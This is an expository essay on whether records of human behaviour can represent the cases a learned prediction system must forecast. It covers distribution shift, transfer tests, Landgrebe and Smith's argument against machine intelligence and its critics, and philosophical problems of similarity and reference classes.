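# Whether records of human behaviour can represent the behaviour a learned system must predict

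## What it means for a record of behaviour to be representative

Behavioural prediction means using records of what people have done to forecast what people will do. Lenders forecast who will repay a loan, and the makers of driverless cars forecast whether someone at the kerb will step out. Most such systems now learn from examples, each of which pairs a description of a person and a situation with what the person then did. Training searches many possible rules for the one whose predictions come closest, on average, to the recorded acts. The system in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026), for instance, learns from logs of people's computer use to predict a user's next eight events from the last 16 recorded.

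A rule learned this way predicts later cases only as well as the record matches them. A record that matches them well enough is a representative sample. Some philosophers and scientists hold that no record of human behaviour can be representative, because people keep changing and every situation is new. If they are right, a lender or a court that relies on a forecast from such a record is judging someone by a past that may have no bearing on them. Otherwise, whoever holds enough records can foresee what people will do and perhaps steer it, which is what worries people who fear prediction.

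### Representative of whom, and for what

Statisticians have argued over the meaning of "representative" for more than a century. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace formal sampling to Anders Nicolai Kiaer, who proposed it to the International Statistical Institute in 1895. Kiaer compared a sample and its population to a small barrel and a large one. If scoops from both show the same mix wherever anyone checks, it is fair to assume that the unchecked contents match too. Chasalow and Levy point out that the underlying ideal of a miniature that matches the population on every variable at once is impossible. Nobody can check every variable, and every combination of variables would have to match too.

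Sampling can still work, because a sample has to match the population only on what bears on the question. Chasalow and Levy repeat a textbook example in which the average length of people's right arms is estimated from the people whose left arms are closest to the average. The estimate will be good, but the same sample would be useless for finding out how much arm lengths vary, since the selection excludes everyone with long or short arms.

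Whether a sample is representative depends on the population it stands for and the purpose it serves. For a system that predicts behaviour, a sample is representative if the frequencies that would alter the prediction match those in the cases on which people will use the system. Those cases make up the target population, which consists of certain people in certain situations during a certain period. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a study of skin-cancer detection, stresses that matching one population does not guarantee matching another.

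*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) contrasts the miniature, which matches the population's proportions, with coverage, which requires only some cases from every relevant group. Data with coverage are often more useful, because an analyst who knows the true proportions can restore them afterwards but cannot recover a group that is missing altogether.

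### Who, what and when

Sampling bias is a systematic difference between a record and the population it is meant to represent. It can arise from the choice of people to study. In 1929 Helen and Robert Lynd published *Middletown*, a study of Muncie, Indiana, which many readers took as a portrait of America. Chasalow and Levy recount that the Lynds left the town's growing black population out of their results. More interviews of the same kind would not have corrected this, because a larger sample with the same skew reduces random error but not bias.

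A record can also include the right people but miss what matters about them. In *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, Malik (2020) notes that quantitative work on people has to use proxies, measurable stand-ins for the thing of interest. Malik also lists a known hazard of such data, which is that behaviour can reflect norms or constraints instead of preference. For example, a pedestrian who waits behind a barrier looks the same in a table of crossings as one who chose to let the car pass.

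Whether a record is representative also depends on its date. In the 1880s American life insurers charged black applicants the standard premium for two-thirds of the standard benefit. They justified this with the 1870 census and other data, which showed higher mortality among black Americans. Campaigners replied that the Civil War had broken the link between past and future, so figures from so soon after slavery could not represent the lives of free people. Chasalow and Levy observe that the dispute was less about whether the data were accurate when collected than about whether they still applied. The campaigners also argued that equal treatment was a matter of right, whatever the mortality data showed.

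### When the mix changes and when people change

Suppose that pedestrians give way to an approaching car 90% of the time by day and 60% of the time at night, and that 80% of the crossings in a record took place by day. The average in the record is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. A company wants to run cars on a street where half the crossings happen at night. The true rate there is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%, so a forecast of 84% is nine percentage points too high.

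People on that street behave like the people in the record, but a larger share of them cross after dark. This is covariate shift, a change in the mix of situations but not in how people behave in each kind of situation. (Covariates are the recorded descriptions of person and situation.) The analyst can correct for it by reweighting the record. Each night crossing counts 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 times and each day crossing counts 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 times, which gives an average of 75%. This requires no new observations of behaviour, but the analyst must know the mix on the new street, and the record must note whether it was dark and contain enough night crossings to support an estimate.

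Suppose next that people learn that driverless cars always brake, and the share who give way at night falls to 30%. The true rate is now 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. This is called conditional shift, which means that people behave differently in situations recorded as the same kind. Reweighting the old record still gives 75%, because the record doesn't contain the new night-time rate.

The record's 84% is 24 points above the true 60%, with nine points coming from the changed mix and 15 from changed behaviour. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) splits real differences between places in the same way. Many papers call conditional shift "concept shift" or "Y|X-shift". A few, including *TAFFY* (2026), instead use "conditional shift" to mean a change in the covariates within each class of outcome.

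Which of the two shifts appears to explain a drop in accuracy depends on which variables the record contains. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on US census data from 20,000 Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It was right for 81.7% of Californians and 71.4% of people in Puerto Rico. Most of that 10.3-point drop looked like conditional shift, meaning that people with the same job and schooling had different incomes in the two places. Adding a column for English proficiency reduced the drop to 2.1 points, so much of the apparent difference in how work relates to pay came from a variable missing from the dataset. The same column made no significant difference when the California model was applied to South Dakota, so no standard list of columns would make a record safe to rely on.

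The pedestrian example can be read in the same way. If the old record had noted whether each car was driverless, and had included some driverless cars from a time when people already knew how they brake, the new behaviour would have appeared as a change in the mix of cars, with more of the kind that people seldom wait for. A record made before driverless cars existed could not have shown this. A change in people and an omission from the record can therefore produce the same numbers, and a failed forecast alone is not enough to tell which happened.

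Real data contain a good deal of conditional shift. Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of datasets, mostly from different places, in which accuracy fell by more than eight points from one dataset to the other. Conditional shift accounted for over half of the fall in 87% of the pairs. Because they selected pairs with large falls, this figure describes the makeup of those falls and doesn't measure how often they occur. Among the natural shifts they studied, changes of mix were prominent only between years. A model for public health insurance in New York lost 6.4 points of accuracy between 2010 and 2017, and conditional shift explained just 13% of that loss. This is somewhat reassuring for predicting the near future from the near past, but it covers only one outcome in one state.

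Jin and colleagues reached a milder conclusion from psychology experiments. They analysed 680 studies at 65 sites, where laboratories had run the same experiments on different people, and tried to predict the result at one site from the result at another. Even after they reweighted by traits such as age, gender, education and political ideology, their 95% prediction intervals contained the other site's result less than 95% of the time. Yet once they scaled each shift by the ordinary variation in the data, the conditional shift (the change in how people with the same measured traits respond) was usually smaller than the covariate shift (the change in the traits of those taking part). It also tended to be larger where the covariate shift was larger, so a measured change in who takes part gives some warning of an unmeasured change in how they respond. Jin and colleagues limit this finding to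 settings like their own, where differences between sites are small and accidental. Pedestrians who have learned that a car will always brake all change their behaviour in the same direction, and the covariates may not show it.

### Held-out tests and transfer tests

The usual way to check a learned rule is to train it on part of the record and measure its accuracy on the rest. In a random fifth of the pedestrian record, held out for testing, about 80% of the crossings happened by day, and the pedestrian gave way in about 84% overall. A system that forecasts 84% passes this held-out test whether the true rate on the new street is 84%, 75% or 60%. The test can detect overfitting, in which a rule fits accidental features of its training examples, but it cannot detect either kind of shift, because the held-out cases come from the same streets and months as the training cases.

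A transfer test uses a new task, group, place or period, and a model can score much lower on it than on held-out records from the source it was trained on. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs to train models to predict which of 1,513 patients with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks. The models' balanced accuracy, which is 0.50 for guessing, averaged 0.72 on the patients they had learned from, 0.60 on held-out patients from the same trial and 0.54 on patients from the other trials. It was also 0.54 when models were trained on four trials and tested on the fifth. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that patients may differ too much between trials, that the trials may not have collected the right information (social circumstances, for example), or that outcomes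 may depend on the context of each trial. Remission is a medical outcome, not an act, but held-out scores from a single source can also overstate how well a model will predict behaviour elsewhere.

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) predicted the sure sum of money that people consider as good as a given lottery. Flexible machine-learning methods slightly beat standard economic theories on held-out answers from the same pool of subjects, for most pools, but the ranking changed on new pools. Andrews and colleagues divided each method's error by the lowest error that any of their methods could achieve on the new pool. The 5th and 95th percentiles of that ratio were 1.02 and 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, an economic model with few adjustable parameters, and 1.02 and 6.42 for a random forest, a flexible method that averages many decision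 trees. The difference nearly disappeared when every pool had faced the same lotteries, so the flexible methods did worse mainly because of covariate shift, here a change in which lotteries people saw. Reweighting can correct covariate shift in principle, but the shift still makes predictions worse when the new situations are scarce in the record.

Recent work on general models of behaviour often tests them both in areas of behaviour they trained on and in areas they did not. Chiron, the model in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), predicted new people's answers with an accuracy of 0.522 in the 25 areas it had trained on and 0.391 in four areas left out of its prediction training. The best competing model's accuracy also fell, from 0.425 to 0.370, so part of Chiron's drop may be because the four areas are harder to predict. But Chiron's lead shrank from about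 ten percentage points to two, so most of its advantage was limited to the areas it had trained on.

A transfer test shows only whether a pattern holds under the kind of change the test includes. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) distinguishes testing on new participants in the same experiment, which shows whether a pattern recurs in other people, from testing under new rules or incentives, which shows whether it survives a change of setting. The computer-use study trained on two weeks of each person's activity and tested on the fourth week, so it can show whether habits last a couple of weeks but not whether they last through a new job.

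### One person's act, a group's rate, a believable human

How closely a record must match its target also depends on what the system is for. It may have to predict what one particular person will do next, estimate how often people in a group take a given action, or only produce behaviour that passes as human, such as that of pedestrians in a driving simulator.

A system that always answers "gives way" is right about nine in ten daytime pedestrians but never identifies one who will step into the road. Its answers also wrongly imply that everyone in the group gives way. A system that reports "90%" gets the group rate exactly right but still can't identify those who will step out. Predicting a group's rate requires a record whose proportions match the target population's or can be corrected to match. Errors about individuals may cancel out in that rate. Predicting what an individual will do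 also requires information that distinguishes that person from others in the same situation, such as the person's own history. Simulating a believable pedestrian requires only that the record cover the range of things people do at a kerb, in roughly any proportions, because a pedestrian who steps out looks human in any single scene.

Researchers do not always distinguish between matching a group's answers overall and matching each person's answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) points out that shuffling a model's predicted answers to a survey question among the respondents leaves the average and spread unchanged, even though each prediction now belongs to the wrong person. Of 52 empirical papers that used model-generated answers in place of human ones, 35 had checked only the averages. Six had compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, but none of the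 six reported whether the model did better than predicting the average answer for everyone.

In practice too, a simulation can match the behaviour of a group without matching that of its members. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), agents running on a language model reproduced how cooperation in a group of people developed over time, but not the variety of individual strategies or how people's choices depended on circumstances. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) compared six ways of simulating a day at the office with what real workers did. On all 13 of its measures of how activities were distributed, the error was smaller when everyone's data were pooled than when each person was compared separately, so a simulator could produce a realistic average day while getting individual routines wrong.

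Conditional shift affects the three targets unequally. After pedestrians learn that driverless cars brake, they wait less often at night. A simulated pedestrian who still waits will look human, but a forecast from the same record of how often people wait at night will be off by 30 points.

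## The argument that human behaviour cannot be sampled

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, have made the fullest case that no record of human behaviour can be representative. Since 2019 they have argued that no computer will ever match general human intelligence, partly on the grounds that human behaviour has no stable distribution, meaning no fixed set of frequencies for a sample to match. If they are right, collecting more records would not help. Reweighting could not repair the pedestrian forecast either, because there would be no true mix of crossings to reweight towards.

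### Three obstacles to learning conversation

*There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) begins with spam filtering, a case where machine learning works. The input is the sender, subject and text of a message, and the output is a person's decision to move it to the spam folder. People make this decision often and in much the same way, so a company can collect many examples. A model trained on them will predict the decision usefully for new messages if they are similar enough to the old ones.

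They think conversation differs from spam in three respects. It does not meet the assumptions of any known type of mathematical model. It varies as much as human culture does, so nobody could collect enough of it. And the words alone do not settle what a speaker means, because much of the meaning is implicit and never enters the record. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, accepts their conclusion and cites their example of a pause. How long a silence should last depends on whether the speakers are at a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, on their social standing, and on whether one of them has just looked at a phone, none of which a transcript contains.

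To show why the usual models fail, Landgrebe and Smith imagine a conversation between Mary and Jack. In the seventh round, Mary says something that requires Jack to think back to the third and also reminds him of an experience she knows nothing about. He answers with that experience in mind, so his answer surprises Mary, though it makes sense to him. Simple models of a sequence assume that each step depends only on the one before (the Markov property), and Jack's answer breaks that assumption. Landgrebe and Smith call such utterances "erratic" and compare them to radioactive decay, in which each event is purely random.

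But Jack's answer depends on a memory missing from the record, so it isn't random. The Puerto Rican incomes in the census data similarly depended partly on a missing column for English. More of Jack's history would make the answer less surprising, though some of that history may be impossible to get. The comparison with decay also works against the conclusion. Nobody can predict when a particular atom will decay, but physicists can predict very accurately what share of a large sample will decay in a year, and the same paper lists decay over time among the processes that equations describe well.

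As evidence, Landgrebe and Smith cited GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It had answered only 4.1% of test questions correctly, and a typical question was which American state is the largest by land mass. That score proved to be weak evidence of the method's limits, since later models that also learned by predicting the next word have passed as human in conversation tests.

### Systems whose variables change

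In their next paper, *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2021) extend the argument from conversation to all behaviour. They divide the world into "logic systems", such as steam engines, and "complex systems", such as people, animals and the weather. They describe any system by its state variables, the quantities that can change over time. All possible combinations of these variables' values make up the system's phase space.

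A steam engine's phase space, the set of states it can be in, is fixed. Its pistons change position, but they never acquire a new kind of property. A child who learns to walk, swim or play tag does acquire one, and a model built earlier has no variable for the new behaviour. Records of pedestrian behaviour from before driverless cars have the same defect, because they have no column for whether a car is driverless.

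Complex systems are also context-dependent, which means they follow different principles in different surroundings, and these can change at any time. Lastly, they are non-ergodic, which Landgrebe and Smith illustrate with children in a school playground. Patterns emerge in the children's play but can change at any moment, for any of an open-ended number of reasons. They write that no laws can be deduced, however long someone watches.

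They conclude from this that samples of such behaviour are "never representative". They say sampling requires a distribution that either belongs to a known mathematical family or has a shape an analyst can reliably estimate, and behaviour on a playground meets neither condition. They argue that a chatbot trained on recorded conversations will therefore fail, in the next conversation or one soon after, and that a self-driving car will meet situations missing from its training data, such as a flock of birds flying low across the road while a child runs out after a ball.

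The birds and the ball do show that a record will miss some combinations of events. How much this matters depends on how often those combinations occur and what the forecast is for. A teacher who cannot predict which child will start the next game may still know roughly how many children will play football on a dry day. Landgrebe and Smith say that weather forecasts are never accurate "over longer periods", which is compatible with a good forecast of tomorrow's rain.

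The argument reached its full form in Landgrebe and Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, with a second edition in 2025. It runs as follows:

- A machine with human-level intelligence would need software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
- To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
- Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
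- The human brain and nervous system are a complex system, so a machine with human-level intelligence is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith say that mathematics itself, rather than a shortage of data or computing power, makes a machine of this kind impossible, and they compare it to a perpetual motion machine. They argue that a neural network cannot model human dialogue or ethics because nobody can collect representative samples to train it on. Their reason, quoted in a reader's review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Your Book Review* (2023), is that new behaviour can emerge at every stage, so the examples come from "a constantly changing, evasive distribution".

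### One history and many

Much of this argument depends on ergodicity, which Landgrebe and Smith (2026) define formally in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. A process is ergodic if the averages over one long history match the averages over all possible histories. Suppose half of all pedestrians always give way to cars and the other half never do. Following one pedestrian for years would give a rate of either 100% or 0%, while watching many pedestrians for a day would give about 50%. The two averages differ, so the process is not ergodic.

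The formal definition starts with a set of possible states, a probability measure μ that gives the probability of any collection of states A, and a rule T that moves the system forward by one step. The rule must leave the probabilities unchanged, so that μ(T⁻¹(A)) = μ(A), where T⁻¹(A) is the collection of states that T moves into A. The system is ergodic if every collection with T⁻¹(A) = A has a probability of 0 or 1, which means that the system does not split into separate regions that no history ever leaves. The pedestrians do split in this way, because those who always give way form a region with a probability of one half that nobody enters or leaves.

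In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved what follows from ergodicity. If f is some quantity measured at each step, such as whether a pedestrian gave way, then its average along almost any single history approaches its expected value across all states:

(1/n) × [f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] → E[f] as n grows.

An observer of an ergodic process can learn its averages from one history, given enough time. With a non-ergodic process, what the observer sees can depend on where that history began.

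Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the difference between the two averages with a gamble described by Ole Peters, who studies ergodicity in economics. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins as often as they lose loses about 5% of their wealth per round, because the factor per round is √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949.

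Two rounds show how both can be true. A player who starts with $100 ends with $225 after two wins, $90 after one win and one loss in either order, and $36 after two losses. These four histories are equally likely, and their average is $110.25, which is 5% growth per round, but the player loses money in three of them. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, almost all of it from a few very lucky players, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 cents.

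The gamble is a good warning against predicting individuals from group averages. A lender who knew only that the players' average wealth was growing would be wrong about most borrowers. But the gamble does not show that the process cannot be sampled. Anyone with a record of a few thousand rounds could work out the odds, and from them both the average and the typical result. Landgrebe and Smith seem to expect this reply, because they add that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity.

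That caveat shifts the burden to a different claim. By the 2026 definition, a process is non-ergodic if its average along one history differs from the average over all histories, or never settles down. In the playground example, "non-ergodic" meant that nobody could find any laws at all, which is much stronger. The gamble is non-ergodic only in the weaker sense, and so are the two kinds of pedestrian. Proving that human behaviour is non-ergodic in the weaker sense would not show that it has no learnable patterns, and Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim to conclude that nobody can sample it. (What a learner can achieve with a non-ergodic source is a separate mathematical question.)

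### From the record to new cases

The 2026 paper connects ergodicity to machine learning through two measures of error. Training looks for a rule f with a low empirical risk, which is its average error on the n recorded cases:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Here xᵢ describes a person and situation, yᵢ is what the person did, and the loss ℓ is a penalty for a wrong prediction. The true risk is the expected penalty on cases drawn from a distribution D:

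R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Empirical risk is a good guide to true risk only if the record and the new cases come from the same distribution. With a penalty of 1 for each mistake, the rule that every pedestrian gives way has an empirical risk of 0.16 on the old record, where 84% gave way. On the new street its true risk is 0.25 if only the mix of day and night has changed, and 0.40 if people have also learned that driverless cars brake. Landgrebe and Smith are right that a low empirical risk does not guarantee a low true risk in such cases. They make the same point about AI benchmarks, since a fixed set of test questions cannot show how a model will do when the questions change, but they accept that flaws in benchmarks don't prove that machines lack the ability being tested.

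Their next step is harder to defend. They write D₀ for the training distribution and D₁ for the distribution of the cases in use, and express the problem as

D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀.

They claim that this always holds for behaviour produced by human intelligence. But ∪ joins sets, and a distribution assigns probabilities to cases and is not itself a set. The formula therefore has no standard meaning, and the reader has to supply one.

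The formula may mean only that the two distributions differ. In that case it describes covariate shift, which reweighting can sometimes correct, or conditional shift. Read more literally, D₀ and D₁ are sets of cases, and the formula means that at least one case in use never appeared in training. This is true of human behaviour, but also of many problems that machines learn well. Almost none of the emails that reach a spam filter were in its training data, and the filter works because new messages share features with old ones.

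The set reading also misses cases where learning fails. Suppose the pedestrian record lists only whether it was dark and whether the person gave way. All four combinations already appear, so the new street adds no cases and D₁ ∪ D₀ equals D₀, but the forecast is still 24 points too high. The formula can therefore be true where a model succeeds and false where a model goes badly wrong. To tell these situations apart, an analyst would need to know how common the unfamiliar cases are and whether the old patterns extend to them, and the formula includes neither.

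### What the authors concede

Landgrebe and Smith accept that machine learning can be useful on some human data. Besides the spam filter, they allow in their 2019 paper that a machine might learn to book a haircut or a hotel room by telephone, because such calls follow a stereotyped course. They expected similar systems to satisfy a double-digit percentage of customer requests. They also report that neural networks predict road traffic and electricity use well, because the data are repetitive, long records exist, and traffic follows the rhythm of the day and the working week.

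In 2021, Landgrebe and Smith also accept that animals have many recurrent patterns, such as cycles of sleep, feeding and sexual behaviour, and that people use trust and social norms to make one another more predictable. They still think predictability is very low, citing how common conflict is. In the book they call themselves "fervent optimists" about the kinds of AI they consider achievable. By 2026 they also grant that language models produce mostly correct syntax and are effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output.

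These concessions involve human behaviour. People move messages to the spam folder, and road traffic results from thousands of people deciding when and where to travel. If models can predict these things from records, then some records of human behaviour are representative enough to learn from, and "never" is too strong.

Landgrebe and Smith can reply that such patterns cover only "partial processes" and not the whole system. This distinction is fair for their purpose, since a machine with general intelligence would have to handle whatever came up. But most behavioural prediction is about partial processes. A lender wants to know whether people will repay a loan and doesn't need to reproduce their conversation. For the lender, the remaining question is how much of the relevant behaviour repeats and for how long.

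They predict that as a model's scope widens, the shifting nature of the underlying behaviour will show up in the training data, and the model will fit samples that differ from reality. Results for the behavioural model Chiron partly match this prediction. Chiron still worked outside the areas it had trained on, but it lost most of its lead over its best competitor there.

### Whether the argument proves too much

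People also learn from the past. A forty-year-old has met a tiny, skewed sample of people in a few places. If samples of human behaviour are never representative, it is hard to explain how this person can hold a conversation or cross a road. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledged in 2019 that using language well requires people to draw on their past experiences. They also wrote that practical experience teaches people to sort the things around them into "predictable patterns".

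They answer that people do something other than generalise from samples. The 2019 paper points out that a speaker does not have to predict their own next remark, because they decide it. In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith go further and say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", which is what they mean by intelligence. As Simon (2024) describes their view in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, the brain may do some computational modelling, but this is not the basis of intelligence, because coping with the world is too hard to compute.

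This would explain why people succeed where they think machines must fail, but it does not explain how the ability works. It is also hard to reconcile with what they say about experience. A pedestrian who meets a driverless car for the first time has no preparation for that car but has years of preparation for traffic. If that old experience helps with the new car, then a past sample can be useful in a new situation that it does not match exactly. And if a person can use a sample this way, the lack of an exact match cannot by itself be what stops a machine.

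William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher also at Buffalo, makes a related point in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He argues that the book sets the standard too high by requiring self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable either, and he would judge the cars by whether they have fewer serious accidents in total. People also miss puns and respond badly in emergencies. Rapaport adds that every model must leave something out, because an agent that attended to everything could never act. People get by with partial models, so a machine might too.

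The book's standard is "adequate" models, so the charge that it demands perfection is not quite fair. Another reviewer, the philosopher Jonathan Simon, takes "adequate" to mean that a model's predictions are accurate enough for the task. But on that reading, impossibility has to be argued task by task, because a forecast that is off by five points may be good enough for planning a pedestrian crossing but useless for deciding whether a car should brake.

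Rapaport also separates two meanings of "cannot". It may mean that no mathematical method known today can model a complex system, or that no such method could exist. The book asserts the second, but its evidence mostly supports the first. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book. It appeals instead to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought that the necessary advance would never come, though people who lived before calculus could not have imagined calculus either.

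In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith repeat the claim without supplying the proof. They write that they do not think the human mind can create mathematics that models complex systems "holistically", whether by hand or with the help of optimisation algorithms. This is an opinion about what mathematicians will achieve, and it applies only to holistic models. Landgrebe and Smith accept partial models, and a partial model is enough to forecast one kind of behaviour.

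Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, questions what it means to cope with a complex system. Individuals do not cope very well with hurricanes or stock market crashes, and their best tools for hurricanes are flawed computer models. If flawed models are enough for coping, machines can have them too. Otherwise, people don't cope either, and nobody can hold the same failure against machines.

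Simon's other objection bears more directly on prediction. Emulating a system can mean copying one particular example of it or producing a new example of the same type. Nobody can forecast to the minute when a hurricane now at sea will reach land, but meteorologists can build models that behave like hurricanes in general. Simon argues that a machine could likewise have human-level intelligence without copying any actual person.

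In a passage of the 2026 paper aimed at a different opponent, Landgrebe and Smith say that an exact simulation of a brain would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one history and would not predict an open environment. Both points are objections to copying a particular person, but neither rules out producing a new example of the type.

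Simon's point is enough to defend a simulated pedestrian, which only has to be a new example of the type. Forecasting what one person will do next comes closest to copying that person, so the missing memories and unrecorded circumstances in the Mary and Jack example matter most there. Even so, forecasting only whether Jack will repay a loan does not require a copy of his brain.

Simon also doubts that computers lack the features that make a system complex. During training, a neural network's settings change constantly and can get stuck in one region of their possible values, which is non-ergodic behaviour. Language models also have a mechanism called attention, which lets them use earlier context, such as what Mary said in round three, when they respond to round seven. This weakens the Mary and Jack example as an objection to machines in general, although a model still cannot use a memory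 that Jack never mentioned.

### Sequences that were not in the training data

Landgrebe and Smith end their 2026 paper by predicting that tests with constantly renewed, held-out data will show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes). They say that puzzles given to so-called reasoning models already show this. Taken literally, the prediction fails for any chatbot that answers a newly worded question sensibly, so they presumably mean sequences that are new in some deeper way. The proofs of open mathematical problems that AI systems produced in 2026 are strong evidence that machines can come up with something new, but they are not evidence about whether machines can predict human behaviour.

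## Whether every situation is new

Landgrebe and Smith's argument draws on a simpler idea, which many people accept without any mathematics. On this view, each situation is new, so a sample of past situations is already out of date when someone uses it. Stafford (2026) gives a recent version in *Predicting human behaviour*, arguing that data on past behaviour have "limited value in predicting behaviour in new circumstances" because people adapt to experience and differ from one another.

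Some people who say that every situation is new mean only that no situation recurs in every detail. This is true, but it doesn't rule out prediction. No two stones fall through exactly the same air, and physicists can still predict how they fall because almost none of the differences matter.

The claim that every situation is new is more serious if it means that situations never repeat in the ways that determine what people do. Whether that is true is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between crossing a road and choosing a spouse. Others mean that people keep inventing kinds of action that did not exist when the record began, which could be true even if people mostly repeat themselves.

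### Single cases and classes

The economist Ludwig von Mises built the idea into a theory of probability in *Human Action* (1949), which separates class probability from case probability. Class probability applies when we know how a whole class behaves but know nothing about a single member except that it belongs to the class. Mises's example is a lottery in which five of ninety tickets will win. Case probability applies when we know some of the factors that determine a particular event but not the others. Mises thought the two had nothing in common except incomplete knowledge, and that forecasts of human action involve case probability.

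A doctor who knows that 70% of people with a disease recover may tell a patient that the probability of recovery is 0.7. Mises accepted this as long as the doctor means only that about seven in ten such patients recover. He thought elections were different because the features that put the 1944 election in the class of American presidential elections had no bearing on whether Roosevelt would win it.

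Mises also imagines two football teams, the Blues and the Yellows. The Blues have won every match so far. Mises denies that this is knowledge about a class, because if it were, we would have to conclude that the Blues always win and have no doubt about tomorrow's match. But a run of wins does not justify certainty. Someone who has seen the Blues win ten matches out of ten can treat those matches as a sample and still expect an occasional loss. One standard estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the record, which gives the Blues an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of winning the next match.

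Mises is right that a rate in a group does not show what one member will do, but this is as true of patients as of voters, so it does not separate nature from human action. A lender with 10,000 borrowers is in much the same position as a doctor. The borrowers form a useful class only if the features that define it are related to repayment, and the lender has to use evidence to find out whether they are.

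### New in what respect

The philosopher Nelson Goodman explained in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that general resemblance cannot settle such questions, because which things are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. In his example, a bystander at an airport may group bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going.

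Goodman also showed that counting shared properties cannot establish which situations are more alike. Three crossings might take place on Monday at noon, Tuesday at noon and Tuesday at midnight. If every collection of things counts as a property that its members share, any two of these crossings share exactly two properties, because both belong to the collection of just those two and to the collection of all three. In a world of n things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties. By this count, the two noon crossings are no more alike than any other pair. They are more alike only if someone decides that daylight matters and the day of the week does not.

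A new situation is one that is not similar to the old ones, so "new", like "similar", is incomplete until someone specifies in what respect. Someone who objects that tonight's crossing is new has to say what is new about it. An analyst can then check whether the record includes that feature and whether people behave differently when it is present. Until then, the objection gives no reason to expect the forecast to fail.

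Even a large set of records may not represent a new case. Every new loan applicant resembles thousands of earlier ones in the recorded columns, but may differ from all of them in some respect that nobody recorded. Goodman raised a deeper difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). The rule that most pedestrians give way fits the crossings recorded so far no better than the rule that most give way until the end of this year and then stop. Anyone who prefers the simpler rule assumes that the date itself makes no difference, and the recorded crossings alone cannot justify that assumption.

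Statisticians and philosophers call a related difficulty the reference class problem, which John Venn described in the 1860s. Suppose a woman of 70 is waiting at the kerb on a rainy night. She belongs to the class of all pedestrians, 84% of whom gave way in the old record, and to the class of pedestrians at night, 60% of whom did. She also belongs to the class of women over 65 on rainy nights, which may have yet another rate. Each rate is correct for its class, but they give different forecasts for the same woman.

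The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But narrow classes often contain few cases. Ten yes-or-no features divide crossings into 1,024 kinds, and twenty divide them into more than a million, so a record of 100,000 crossings would have no examples of most of those kinds. Whether a situation looks new therefore depends on how detailed its description is. Learning methods make predictions about unrecorded kinds using data from similar ones. They may assume, for example, that rain affects old and young pedestrians alike, which may not be true.

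This complicates a warning that Stafford passes on from a talk by Dokyun Lee, a critic of using language models in place of human subjects. Lee argues that a model which has seen situations X₁, X₂ and X₃ can recall them and fill in the points between them, but that this doesn't show it can handle X₄, which lies outside their range. If the situations differ only in the speed of the car, the meaning of "outside" is clear. But a driverless car at 30 kilometres an hour is inside the range of recorded speeds and outside the range of recorded drivers. The forecast will hold if pedestrians respond to speed, but not if they respond to who is driving. Stafford concludes that predicting behaviour in new circumstances requires a causal account of why people act as they do. Such an account would identify which differences between situations matter.

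### The broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a new fact that makes a good rule fail. A sociologist has a formula that predicts whether professors will go to the cinema on a given night. It gives Professor X a 0.90 probability of going, based on age, subject and introversion score. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would keep to the formula, which does not account for broken legs because there were none among the 750 cases the sociologist used to build and check it.

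In Meehl's example, a fact missing from the sample overturns the forecast, but the sociologist still uses past experience to correct it. That experience need not involve professors or cinemas. Meehl explained that the sociologist can use the fact so confidently because a broken leg is one of many injuries that keep people from moving about, and going to the cinema is one of many actions that require moving about. The broken leg is new to the sociologist's table but familiar under this broader description. The example therefore supports distrust of records less than it seems to.

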